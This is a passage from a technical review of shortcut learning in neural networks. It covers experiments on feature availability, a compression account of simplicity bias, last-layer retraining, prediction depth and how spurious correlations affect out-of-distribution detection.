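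Their results are also relevant to how the nuisance feature space grows. When only one feature predicted the label and the others were unrelated to it, training made the unrelated features harder to decode, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Part of a trained network's response to irrelevant features may therefore be left over from its random starting weights. In another series of experiments, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second, the shortcut, agreed with it to varying degrees. The shortcut's decodability stayed roughly constant until the agreement became quite high, so a weak shortcut added little to the network's representation.

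Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that differed in difficulty, using strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string contained a feature that a linear classifier can read. The second half contained one that requires an XOR computation and agreed with the label 90% of the time. In some cases the networks suppressed the XOR feature in favor of the linear one, even when the linear one was less reliable. However, the networks were trained on only 256 examples, and a shortage of data may favor easy features.

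According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), reviewers were mainly concerned that the paper's results might not carry over to real settings such as ImageNet and that it did not control the difficulty of the features. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), added tasks that depend on relations between objects. As its title indicates, complexity is only one of several properties that affect how networks represent a feature.

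### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues addressed the concern about difficulty with a recipe that sets predictivity and availability independently. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The shortcut number has mean yμ_s and the core number has mean yμ_c. Both have variance 1, and within each class they have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of each number is that feature's guess at the label, so a feature's predictivity is

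Pr(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. In this setting the "core" feature is just the more predictive one, since neither determines every label.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The ratio α_s/α_c sets how available the shortcut is relative to the core feature. Raising it makes the shortcut vary more widely in the input but leaves its predictivity unchanged. Availability can also depend on *nesting*, in which the recipe passes a feature through several layers of a random network that the classifier must in effect undo.

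To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test the trained model on 900 points that form an even grid over z_s and z_c. With predictions ŷ of +1 or −1, their measure is equivalent to

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|.

The two features are unrelated on the grid, so a model that uses only the shortcut gets +1 and one that uses only the core feature gets −1. Some use of the shortcut is justified, however, because it carries information about the label. They therefore subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier, which for this kind of data is linear:

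shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

When the shortcut z_s has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature z_c has 0.90, the optimal classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut adds little. The optimal reliance is about −0.67. Hermann and colleagues report a shortcut bias of 0.53 for one model whose decision boundary they plot. A model with that bias would have a reliance of about −0.14 here, which means it would use the two features almost equally. A positive bias therefore means that a model uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but not necessarily more than it uses the core feature. When the predictivities are equal, the optimal reliance is zero, so a positive bias does mean that the model prefers the shortcut.

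### What the networks chose

The standard network had eight layers of ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the more available one. It was also clearly biased toward the shortcut when the shortcut was less predictive (0.85 against 0.90) but 64 times as strong in the input. At those settings, Hermann and colleagues varied the network's shape and found that the bias grew with depth. Nesting the core feature more deeply also increased the bias.

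They then compared types of units in a network with two hidden layers. The shortcut and core features were equally predictive, but the shortcut was 32 times as strong. ReLU and tanh units gave a larger bias than linear units, which gave relatively little. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

All these networks were trained with the squared loss, so the margin argument of Puli and colleagues can't explain the bias. It can't explain the results of Lim and colleagues either.

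In images, a larger feature is more available. In another test, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape encoded one of the two features, with the circle as the shortcut. When the two were equally predictive, an 18-layer image network became more biased toward the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased toward it even if it was less predictive. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds so readily, since a background usually covers more of a picture than the object does.

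Hermann and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match fell much more than an optimal classifier's. Enlarging the bird, graying the background or removing patches of it made the network more accurate on these pictures. These changes also remove information or make the bird clearer, so they don't separate the two causes as well as the artificial data do.

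### Why linear networks lack the bias

When a linear model trains to convergence with the squared loss and no weight penalty, making a feature 64 times as strong makes the best weight on it 1/64 as large, so every prediction stays the same. This is why the linear model in the running example had almost stopped relying on the amplified landscape by the end of training.

Hermann and colleagues give a different argument, based on the neural tangent kernel. Under their assumptions, the kernel of a linear network has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, so changing a feature's availability only rescales the predicted function, and their measure ignores scale. The kernel of a ReLU network has two such patterns, and changing availability alters their mixture. The network then favors the feature with the larger product of availability and mean, αμ. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and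 the core feature's is 0.90, the network would favor the shortcut once its availability exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

The theorem gives the experiments only limited support. Its proof replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together. In that limit, both features would predict nearly every label. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

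### Learning as compression

In the experiments so far, the size of the training set was fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how a network's choice changes as the training set grows. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule leaves a label uncertain. For N training examples, its expected length is

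total length = L(rule) + N · h(rule),

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and h is the average number of bits per label that remain once the rule is known. If a rule is right with probability q and its mistakes are unpredictable, then h = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A hypothetical example shows how the best rule can change twice. Suppose the landscape predicts the recorded label 80% of the time. The animal's shape predicts it 95% of the time, because 5% of the labels are wrong. Most of the wrong labels come from a few careless photographers, whose cameras leave recognizable patterns of dust. A rule that uses the shape and also memorizes the dust patterns predicts 99% of the recorded labels. Let the three rules take 50, 500 and 5,000 bits to describe:

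| Training pictures | Landscape | Shape | Shape and dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **122** | 529 | 5,008 |
| 1,000 | **772** | 786 | 5,081 |
| 10,000 | 7,269 | **3,364** | 5,808 |
| 100,000 | 72,243 | 29,140 | **13,079** |

With few pictures, the landscape gives the shortest description because its rule is short. The shape gives the shortest description after (500 − 50)/(0.722 − 0.286), or about 1,030 pictures, when the savings on corrections exceed the extra length of its rule. The dust patterns do so after about 21,900 pictures. Beyond that point, the best compressor predicts both the animals and the photographers' mistakes, and it fails when the photographers change. Marty and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds a *robustness window*.

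The same formula links dataset size to the agreement rate. In the original running example, the shape is always right, so it overtakes the landscape at N = (L_core − L_short)/h(p). If the shape rule is 450 bits longer than the landscape rule, N is about 1,570 pictures at p = 0.95 and 5,570 at p = 0.99. A more reliable shortcut therefore takes more data to displace, as well as more training steps.

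### Testing the compression account

Marty and colleagues tested the account with a modified version of Colored MNIST. In their first scenario, the digit's shape determines the label and its color agrees with the label 75% of the time. They trained small networks on datasets of increasing size and measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling one feature at a time. The networks relied on color when the dataset was small and on shape when it was large.

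In the second scenario, shape predicts the label correctly only 85% of the time. The pictures come in equal numbers from two environments in which each color stands for opposite labels, so color alone does not predict the label. Each picture also has one of its environment's 50 watermarks in a column of pixels at the edge. A network that memorizes all 100 watermarks can identify a picture's environment and then use color to predict every label. As the dataset grew, the networks relied more on shape up to an intermediate size, then less as they turned to the watermarks.

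The account also predicts where the switches occur, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points across all settings. When the color was made less reliable, the networks stopped using it with less data, and adding watermarks delayed the second switch. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor jumps from one rule to the next. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to networks that use parts of both features, which their candidate rules don't allow.

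The high correlation is less surprising given how they measured the length of a rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the networks had learned that feature. A "short" rule is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The account predicts what a network does with several features from how fast it learns each of them alone, but it doesn't explain why color is easier to learn than shape. The networks also had only two hidden layers, because the method requires training a new network for every point on the curve.

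The watermark result shows another way that networks can come to use more nuisance features. Neither the color nor the watermark predicts the label alone, and the combination is hard to learn, so they aren't a shortcut in the usual sense. With enough data, the networks used both anyway because doing so reduced the loss. More data can make complicated regularities of the training set more useful, even though it makes the accidental details of single pictures less useful.

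### Shortcuts in the frequencies of an image

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, used real images but controlled which parts the network received. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The researchers removed a few of the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained networks from scratch.

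The tasks depended on texture: identifying tissue types under a microscope, fabrics, and kinds of ground, and telling real images from AI-generated ones. A 50-layer network trained on the full images relied mostly on a few low frequencies. Removing them raised its accuracy on familiar data by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are everyday objects with distinct shapes, the gain was only 0.6%. Artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70%, and removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40%.

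The gains on familiar data are the most informative result, because an ideal classifier can't improve by losing information. The low frequencies must have kept the network from making full use of the fine detail. This parallels, on real images, the five points that Shah and colleagues' networks lost because of an easy feature.

However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, because Şirin and colleagues rescaled the images separately for each level of removal. Low frequencies usually account for most of the variation in an image, so removing them and rescaling amplifies the remaining detail. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, this removes a shortcut and also makes the core feature more available. A control with equally amplified detail and the low frequencies left in would help separate the two effects.

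The lowest frequency contributed more of the accuracy when the ground pictures were smaller, rising from 28% at the full width of 224 pixels to 41% at 112 pixels and 47% at 56. Shrinking images to save computation can therefore make a network more dependent on shading. Pretraining on large image collections reduced the problem for some models but not others. Removing low frequencies still improved the accuracy of DinoV2, a general-purpose image model, by up to 1.5% on familiar pictures of ground.

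### Several shortcuts at once

Real data can contain more than one shortcut. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a large pretrained image transformer on versions of ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. One version showed only the objects. Others kept the natural backgrounds, added watermarks that matched the class, or did both. The watermarks varied in size, position and font, as they do in real pictures.

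On test pictures with mismatched backgrounds or watermarks, the network trained on objects alone did well overall. The network trained with backgrounds did worst, and the one trained with watermarks did somewhat better. The network trained with both shortcuts fell between these two, and adding a second watermark did not change this. The harm from the two shortcuts was therefore not additive. The network seems to have relied on the watermark partly in place of the background, much as one feature starves another in the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues.

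The number of nuisance features a network uses is a poor guide to how badly it will fail. A network with two shortcuts may respond to more nuisance features than one with a single strong shortcut and still be more accurate on unfamiliar pictures.

Which shortcut is stronger seems to depend on the data and the test. In the main results of Zhao and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on watermarked pictures scored 98.0% on familiar data, 77.1% with random backgrounds and 73.6% with random watermarks, so the watermarks did slightly more harm. In a separate test with 200 classes, the network's score fell to 38.8% on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, and adding random watermarks lowered it only to 38.2%.

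### Ranking features by strength

In a similar series of experiments on text, researchers took 37 features that a passage can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing code, using hedged language or containing a lie. For each pair, they trained a classifier on data in which the two features always occurred together, then tested it on passages that had only one of them to find out which it had learned. For example, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted them by language.

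They ran 1,326 such contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*. The difference between two strengths predicts how strongly the classifier favors one feature over the other, as chess ratings predict the result of a game. When they left out a pair and predicted its winner from the remaining contests, they were right for 92.4% of pairs when training the whole model and 96.5% when training only a linear classifier, or *probe*, on the model's internal representation.

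Language and altered spelling, which affect a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, although harmful advice did better in a 27-billion-parameter model. For the probes, a feature's strength closely matched a measure of how much it shifted the model's average internal representation, which resembles amplification in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. The match was much looser when the whole model was trained, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.63. A feature's availability therefore depends on how the classifier is trained, as well as on the data and the model. The probe ranking was nearly the same in four other models (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), while the ranking from full training was less consistent (0.82 to 0.92).

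The researchers also added examples in which the stronger feature pointed to the wrong label. The effect depended on the number of these examples, not their share of the data. This is consistent with the max-margin theory, in which the network's final choice depends mostly on whether it can easily fit the minority examples by other means. It fits less well with the slowdown factor 4p(1 − p), which depends only on the share. In a separate test, they added one group of mismatched passages to the training data, such as all the Spanish prose. The classifier then handled the opposite mismatch in 69% of cases, but it generally failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

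These experiments are less rigorous than the others. AI agents wrote much of the code, and the researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they give the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. Training was also unstable when the competing features had similar strength. In those cases, about 40% of the runs that trained the whole model produced a classifier that gave the same answer to almost every passage.

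### How common such gaps are

Constructed data can show that a network will choose an easy feature over a better one, but not how often that choice arises in real tasks. Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut 64 times as strong as the core feature to test the effect. Nobody has measured the corresponding ratio across a representative set of real tasks. For most photographs it isn't clear how to measure it, because the core feature of a cow, for example, is a combination of many properties, some of them easy to extract.

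The frequency experiments come closest to such a survey. When Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies, performance on familiar data improved for all the texture tasks they tested. It hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and fell by about 1% on two other tasks, classifying galaxies and satellite images. But the researchers picked these fields because they expected texture to matter, so the results don't give a rate for image classification in general.

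Most of the constructed datasets also contain only two or three features. This makes it easy to tell which one the network uses, but it leaves few other properties for the network to pick up. To test whether a shortcut enlarges the nuisance feature space, researchers would need many irrelevant features, a shortcut they can add or remove, and a count of the directions that respond in each case.

A feature that is much easier to learn than another may still be the more reliable one. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the strength of CLIP models' bias toward simple functions, measured by comparing the models' sensitivity to low and high frequencies. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar data, including wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Models with a weaker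 bias better resisted tiny changes designed to mislead them.

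## Measurements inside trained networks: what is learned and what is used

Researchers can often decode the core feature from the internal representation of a network trained on data with a strong shortcut, sometimes almost as well as from a network trained without the shortcut. Gradient starvation, however, seems to imply that a network trained with the shortcut learns little of the core feature.

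Part of this conflict comes from reading too much into the theory. The starvation theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues limits how much the output uses the core feature, but it doesn't rule out a network that represents the animal well and bases its answer on the grass. In the very wide networks the theorem covers, the internal representation barely changes during training, so a decoder can still read whatever it could read at the start.

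### Retraining the last layer

The best-known evidence comes from a simple procedure that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on data that contain the shortcut.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a small held-out dataset with equally many examples of each combination of label and shortcut value, so that the shortcut carries no information about the label.
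4. Compute the representation h(x) of each held-out example and fit a new linear classifier to these representations.

In the running example, suppose h(x) has two entries, 0.5·x_core and 2·x_short, and ordinary training gave each an output weight of 1. A cow on grass then scores 2.5, while a cow on sand scores −1.5 and is labeled a camel. Landscape does not help predict the animal in the balanced data, so refitting the output weights on that data moves the shortcut weight to about zero and raises the core weight, say to 4. Every cow now scores 2. Switching from sand to grass still moves h(x) by 4 units, but the output no longer changes. Retraining the last layer therefore removes reliance on the shortcut but leaves the representation's nuisance feature space unchanged.

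Kirichenko and colleagues applied the procedure to two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the shortcut is the presence of negation words such as "never". In CivilComments, where the task is to judge whether a comment is toxic, the shortcut is any mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
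|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In 2022 these results were competitive with those of the best methods that retrained the whole network. The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is useful.

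On Waterbirds, the original output layer already used the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks at three agreement rates and tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain gray background:

| Agreement rate p | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any minority examples recognized birds on a gray background about as well as the one trained on balanced data. The score for a picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So these networks took the bird into account, but the background outweighed it when the two disagreed.

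### What pretraining supplies

All of those Waterbirds networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested how much this mattered in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They skipped the training on Waterbirds and fitted only the last layer of an ImageNet network to the balanced held-out pictures. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for the same network after training on Waterbirds. A larger network was pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, which has many of the same bird species as classes. It scored 94.0% without the training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

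Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence against starvation, since the bird was readable mostly because the network had already learned about birds from other data. The other image datasets are more informative because training on them improved the retrained accuracy of every network tested. On CelebA, the best result rose from 88.3% without training on the portraits to 92.2% with it. Networks evidently learn some of the core feature even when a shortcut is present.

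Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the last layer of each network changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all the datasets, methods of this kind gained at most 1–2% over ordinary training after refitting, so most of their original advantage came from better output weights rather than better features.

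The same study measured how well a linear classifier could decode the shortcut. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during training for many of the networks, while Waterbirds and a set of satellite images showed no consistent trend. This counts against the idea that learning to rely on a shortcut always makes the representation respond to it more, although pretraining had already made these shortcuts easy to decode, leaving little room for an increase. Networks that start from random weights would be a stronger test.

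### Readable features that the output does not use

A decoder has its own training data and weights, so it can detect a weak signal that the network's output layer doesn't use, or combine entries of h(x) in ways the output layer doesn't. High decodability therefore shows only that the information is available in h(x).

The two measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with different amounts of weight decay. The network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best. After last-layer retraining it had the highest, so its features were the best of the group, although its original last layer had used them worst.

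Low reliance on a feature doesn't mean the network represents it poorly either. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard network classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Another network, trained on both normal pictures and pictures with scrambled textures and then on normal pictures alone, did so in only 20.5% of cases. Yet it did better than the standard network on several other tests, including object localization, where shape should matter.

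### Where retraining falls short

The texture experiments also show a limit of refitting only the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the standard network's last layer on the pictures with scrambled textures, its predictions matched the shape in 34.0% of cases. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the figure to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture must therefore lie in the features themselves, which refitting the last layer doesn't change.

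Medical images are another difficult case. In one common task, the network has to detect a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray, and the shortcut is the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining rarely improved networks on this task, and suggested that the output layer might already weight the features correctly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained network remained susceptible to shortcuts.

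If the last layer has lost some of the core feature, earlier layers may still hold it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) combines last-layer retraining with a technique that concatenates the features of all layers and fits a linear classifier to them. A penalty on groups of weights helps select the useful features.

### Separate neurons or separate directions

Retraining works best if the core feature and the shortcut occupy different parts of the representation. Qiu and colleagues had seen neurons specialize in their parity tasks, where each neuron's input weights show what it responds to. In image networks this is harder to see, so they fitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. Very few neurons received large weights both times. (Retraining often uses a penalty that sets most weights to zero. If these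 fits did too, some of the separation could come from the penalty.)

Ordinary retraining on balanced data substantially reduced the output weights on the shortcut neurons relative to those on the core neurons. The loss formula predicts this, since the best shortcut contribution at p = 0.5 is zero. Retraining helped most early in training, when the network had learned the shortcut but was not yet confident about the core feature. This is also consistent with the formula, since the best shortcut contribution shrinks as that confidence grows.

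The separation is less clean in large pretrained networks. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) scored each neuron by how much more it depended on the bird's pixels than on the background's. They then fitted a linear classifier to the Waterbirds training set using only the 100 highest-scoring neurons of the 2,048 in a 50-layer network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%, but a classifier fitted to all the neurons on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%. With DINOv2, dropping the background neurons made the results worse.

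Darbinyan and colleagues separated the two features much better with a linear transformation, which they trained to divide the 50-layer network's representation into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% when it used only the 20 strongest directions in that part. The network therefore represented the bird and the background largely in different directions, although many single neurons responded to both.

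These results don't contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, because the pretrained networks had not been trained on Waterbirds. Training on data with a shortcut might make individual neurons more specialized. Either way, counting neurons is a poor way to measure the nuisance feature space, since one background direction can be spread across hundreds of neurons.

### Speeds set by correlation

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) includes a theorem on how a network learns both core and shortcut features. Each input has a core feature that agrees with the label at a fixed rate, a shortcut whose agreement rate differs between two training environments, and noise. If the shortcut agrees with the label more often on average, a simplified two-layer network without nonlinear units learns both features, but its response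 to the shortcut grows more at every training step. The core feature is imperfect, as in Colored MNIST, and neither feature is easier to extract, so the response to the shortcut grows faster only because the shortcut predicts the label better. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the cow and camel case, where the core feature is always right.

Chen and colleagues also studied correcting the training later with the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which adds a penalty unless the same output layer is optimal in every training environment. With a strong penalty from the start, the network learns almost nothing of either the core feature or the shortcut. If ordinary training has already taught it both, the next step with the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the shortcut. If ordinary training has left the core feature almost unlearned, that step weakens it further. The correction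 mostly selects among features the network has already learned and rarely adds new ones.

The experimental support for this is weaker. On Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues froze the features from ordinary training and applied the penalty to the output layer. Accuracy on the test set with reversed colors was 59.8%. Features from their own method, which makes the network keep learning from examples it gets wrong, gave 70.6%, close to the 72.0% they report as the ceiling. But frozen features can't improve, and when they let the whole network continue to train, accuracy was 67.3%. Later correction therefore seems able to improve the features somewhat, though we can't tell from this figure whether it added new ones or strengthened weak ones.

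On larger real datasets, ordinary features were nearly as good as those from the proposed method. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 77.3% for both, and on satellite images it was 42.0% for ordinary features and 43.5% for the proposed method's features.

### The leading directions of a network's weights

The original dominoes images, which place a digit above a photograph of a car or truck, remain the clearest example of data on which a network ignores an informative feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reexamines them with singular value decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of strength. Each v is the direction in the layer's input that its part responds to, and in the first layer it can be displayed as a picture.

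After ordinary training of a four-layer network, the two strongest first-layer directions were digit detectors, with little signal in the photograph half. Yunis then started again with new random weights and blocked the three strongest directions of every layer, by removing them from each gradient step:

gradient ← gradient · (I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are the blocked directions. Each further round added three more per layer. The networks turned first to finer and finer details of the digits, and only later to the photographs. In the first rounds, switching the photograph to the other class changed almost no predictions. In late rounds it produced errors of more than 60%.

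This does not contradict Shah and colleagues' earlier conclusion about ordinary training, but it shows that the same kind of network can use the photographs once the digits become hard enough to exploit. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why the photographs went unused. Yunis also trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks, using the middle layers of five networks at once. Its accuracy was 65% for networks from early rounds and 69% for those from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis thinks both figures are probably too high, because the classifier was nearly as large as the original network. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how much of the 65% comes from training.

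The order in which the networks changed features is also relevant to the size of the nuisance feature space. The network could have used many directions to detect a single shortcut, the digit, but ordinary training concentrated the strongest first-layer weights on two. That is a small number for a shortcut that determines every prediction, but this count excludes weaker directions, and there was no matching network trained without the shortcut for comparison.

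Yunis compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels, which they could fit only by memorizing. Memorization, by contrast, spread the middle-layer weights over more directions, most clearly in a simple fully connected network. This supports the idea that memorizing minority examples could enlarge the nuisance feature space. But the test is extreme, because every label was random, whereas the running example has only 50 pictures to memorize.

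### Prediction depth

Another measurement, *prediction depth*, can reveal a shortcut while the network is still training. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) predict an example's label at each layer by a vote among the training examples with the most similar representations at that layer. The example's prediction depth is the first layer after which the vote no longer changes. Early layers tend to compute simple features, so an example with a low prediction depth is easy for the network.

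Researchers added a white patch to pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, with its position set by the class, and the mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches classified about 8% of characters without patches correctly, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. On chest X-rays, the mean depth was 53.4 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75.3 when none did.

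In the X-ray network, many examples had already settled at layer 4 or layer 40 after one pass through the data, and the number at each of these layers stayed about the same for the rest of training. Heat maps showed that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant marks, which ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal. The finished network separated sick from healthy patients much better when the sick ones had drains (a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance) than when they did not (0.74). Some of this gap may arise because patients without drains have milder cases that are harder to see.

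Murali and colleagues also used mean depth to predict which half of a domino a network would choose. Both halves always matched the label in training, and at test time they blacked out the half that they had designated as the shortcut:

| Shortcut half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Accuracy, shortcut blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
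| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

The network relied on the core half whenever it was the easier one. The result in the last row is less certain, because accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs. The black rectangle may also have affected the predictions, but that can't easily explain why the same test gave 99% with one shortcut and 51% with another.

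A low prediction depth shows that something is easy but not that it is wrong, since plain digits had a mean depth of 2.2 without any shortcut. The method therefore works best when people have good reason to think a task is hard, as with detecting pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and can then check what the early layers respond to. The votes also come from the internal representation, so prediction depth alone measures what can be decoded from the network, not what the network relies on.

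### When the core feature is readable

The agreement rate matters most in networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on dominoes with digits as the shortcut. At agreement rates of 0.95 and 0.99, they could decode the core half almost as well as from a network trained on that half alone. At a rate of 1, accuracy on mismatched dominoes was 0%, but the core half was still easy to decode when it showed clothing or a second digit. Decoding fell well short only when the core half showed cars and trucks.

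The slowdown factor 4p(1 − p) helps explain this. At p = 1, the core gradient vanishes only once the network has learned the shortcut completely. A core feature can develop before then if it is only slightly harder to learn than the shortcut, but not if it is much harder.

Training time matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues found that the success of later correction on Colored MNIST depended heavily on how long ordinary training had lasted, because the core feature needed time to develop. But Izmailov and colleagues found that training length made little difference to pretrained networks' accuracy after retraining, presumably because most of the features were already there when training began.

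If shortcut neurons crowd out the core feature in small networks, network size should matter too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Izmailov and colleagues tested dozens of pretrained networks. On every image dataset except the X-rays, the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy after retraining. But those networks differed in architecture and pretraining data as well as size. Shah and colleagues found that larger networks didn't help at p = 1, where the dominoes included no minority examples to reward a network for using the photograph.

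## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier of cows and camels can mistake a cow on sand for a camel. It can also fail on an empty pasture, or on a tractor in one, because it has to answer "cow" or "camel" and both are wrong. The experiments so far have mostly measured the first kind of failure. *OOD detection* addresses the second by identifying inputs that belong to none of the known classes, so that the software can decline to answer. A shortcut could make detection harder, since the pasture alone may produce a confident "cow".

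### Scoring an input

A detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Some detectors compute this score from the network's output. The simplest uses the highest probability the network gives to any class. The *energy score* instead combines the output scores s_k of all the classes as ln Σ exp(s_k).

Other detectors use the internal representation h(x). The best known of these calculates the *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class average μ_k,

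min over k of √((h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot. A larger distance means a less familiar input.

The usual measure of error is the *false positive rate at 95% true positives* (FPR95). Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar test inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. A perfect detector scores 0% and a random one scores 95%. Researchers also report the *AUROC*, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. On this measure, a perfect detector scores 100% and a random one scores 50%.

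### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) ran the first systematic test of how shortcuts affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They divided these inputs into two groups. "Spurious OOD" inputs share a background or other shortcut with the training data but not the core feature, while the rest share neither. For Waterbirds, the first group consisted of land and water scenes without birds, and the second of other scenes and photographs of house numbers.

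They trained an 18-layer pretrained network at three agreement rates and used the energy score as the detector. The table gives the FPR95:

| Agreement rate p | Land and water scenes | Other scenes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 21.1% | 15.3% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 55.0% | 43.9% |

Shared backgrounds were the hardest to detect at every agreement rate. The network classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, so the background evidently determined most of these answers.

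But the shortcut can't explain all the errors. At p = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the empty scenes. Background features left over from pretraining might contribute, and feature contamination, which can occur without a shortcut, might too.

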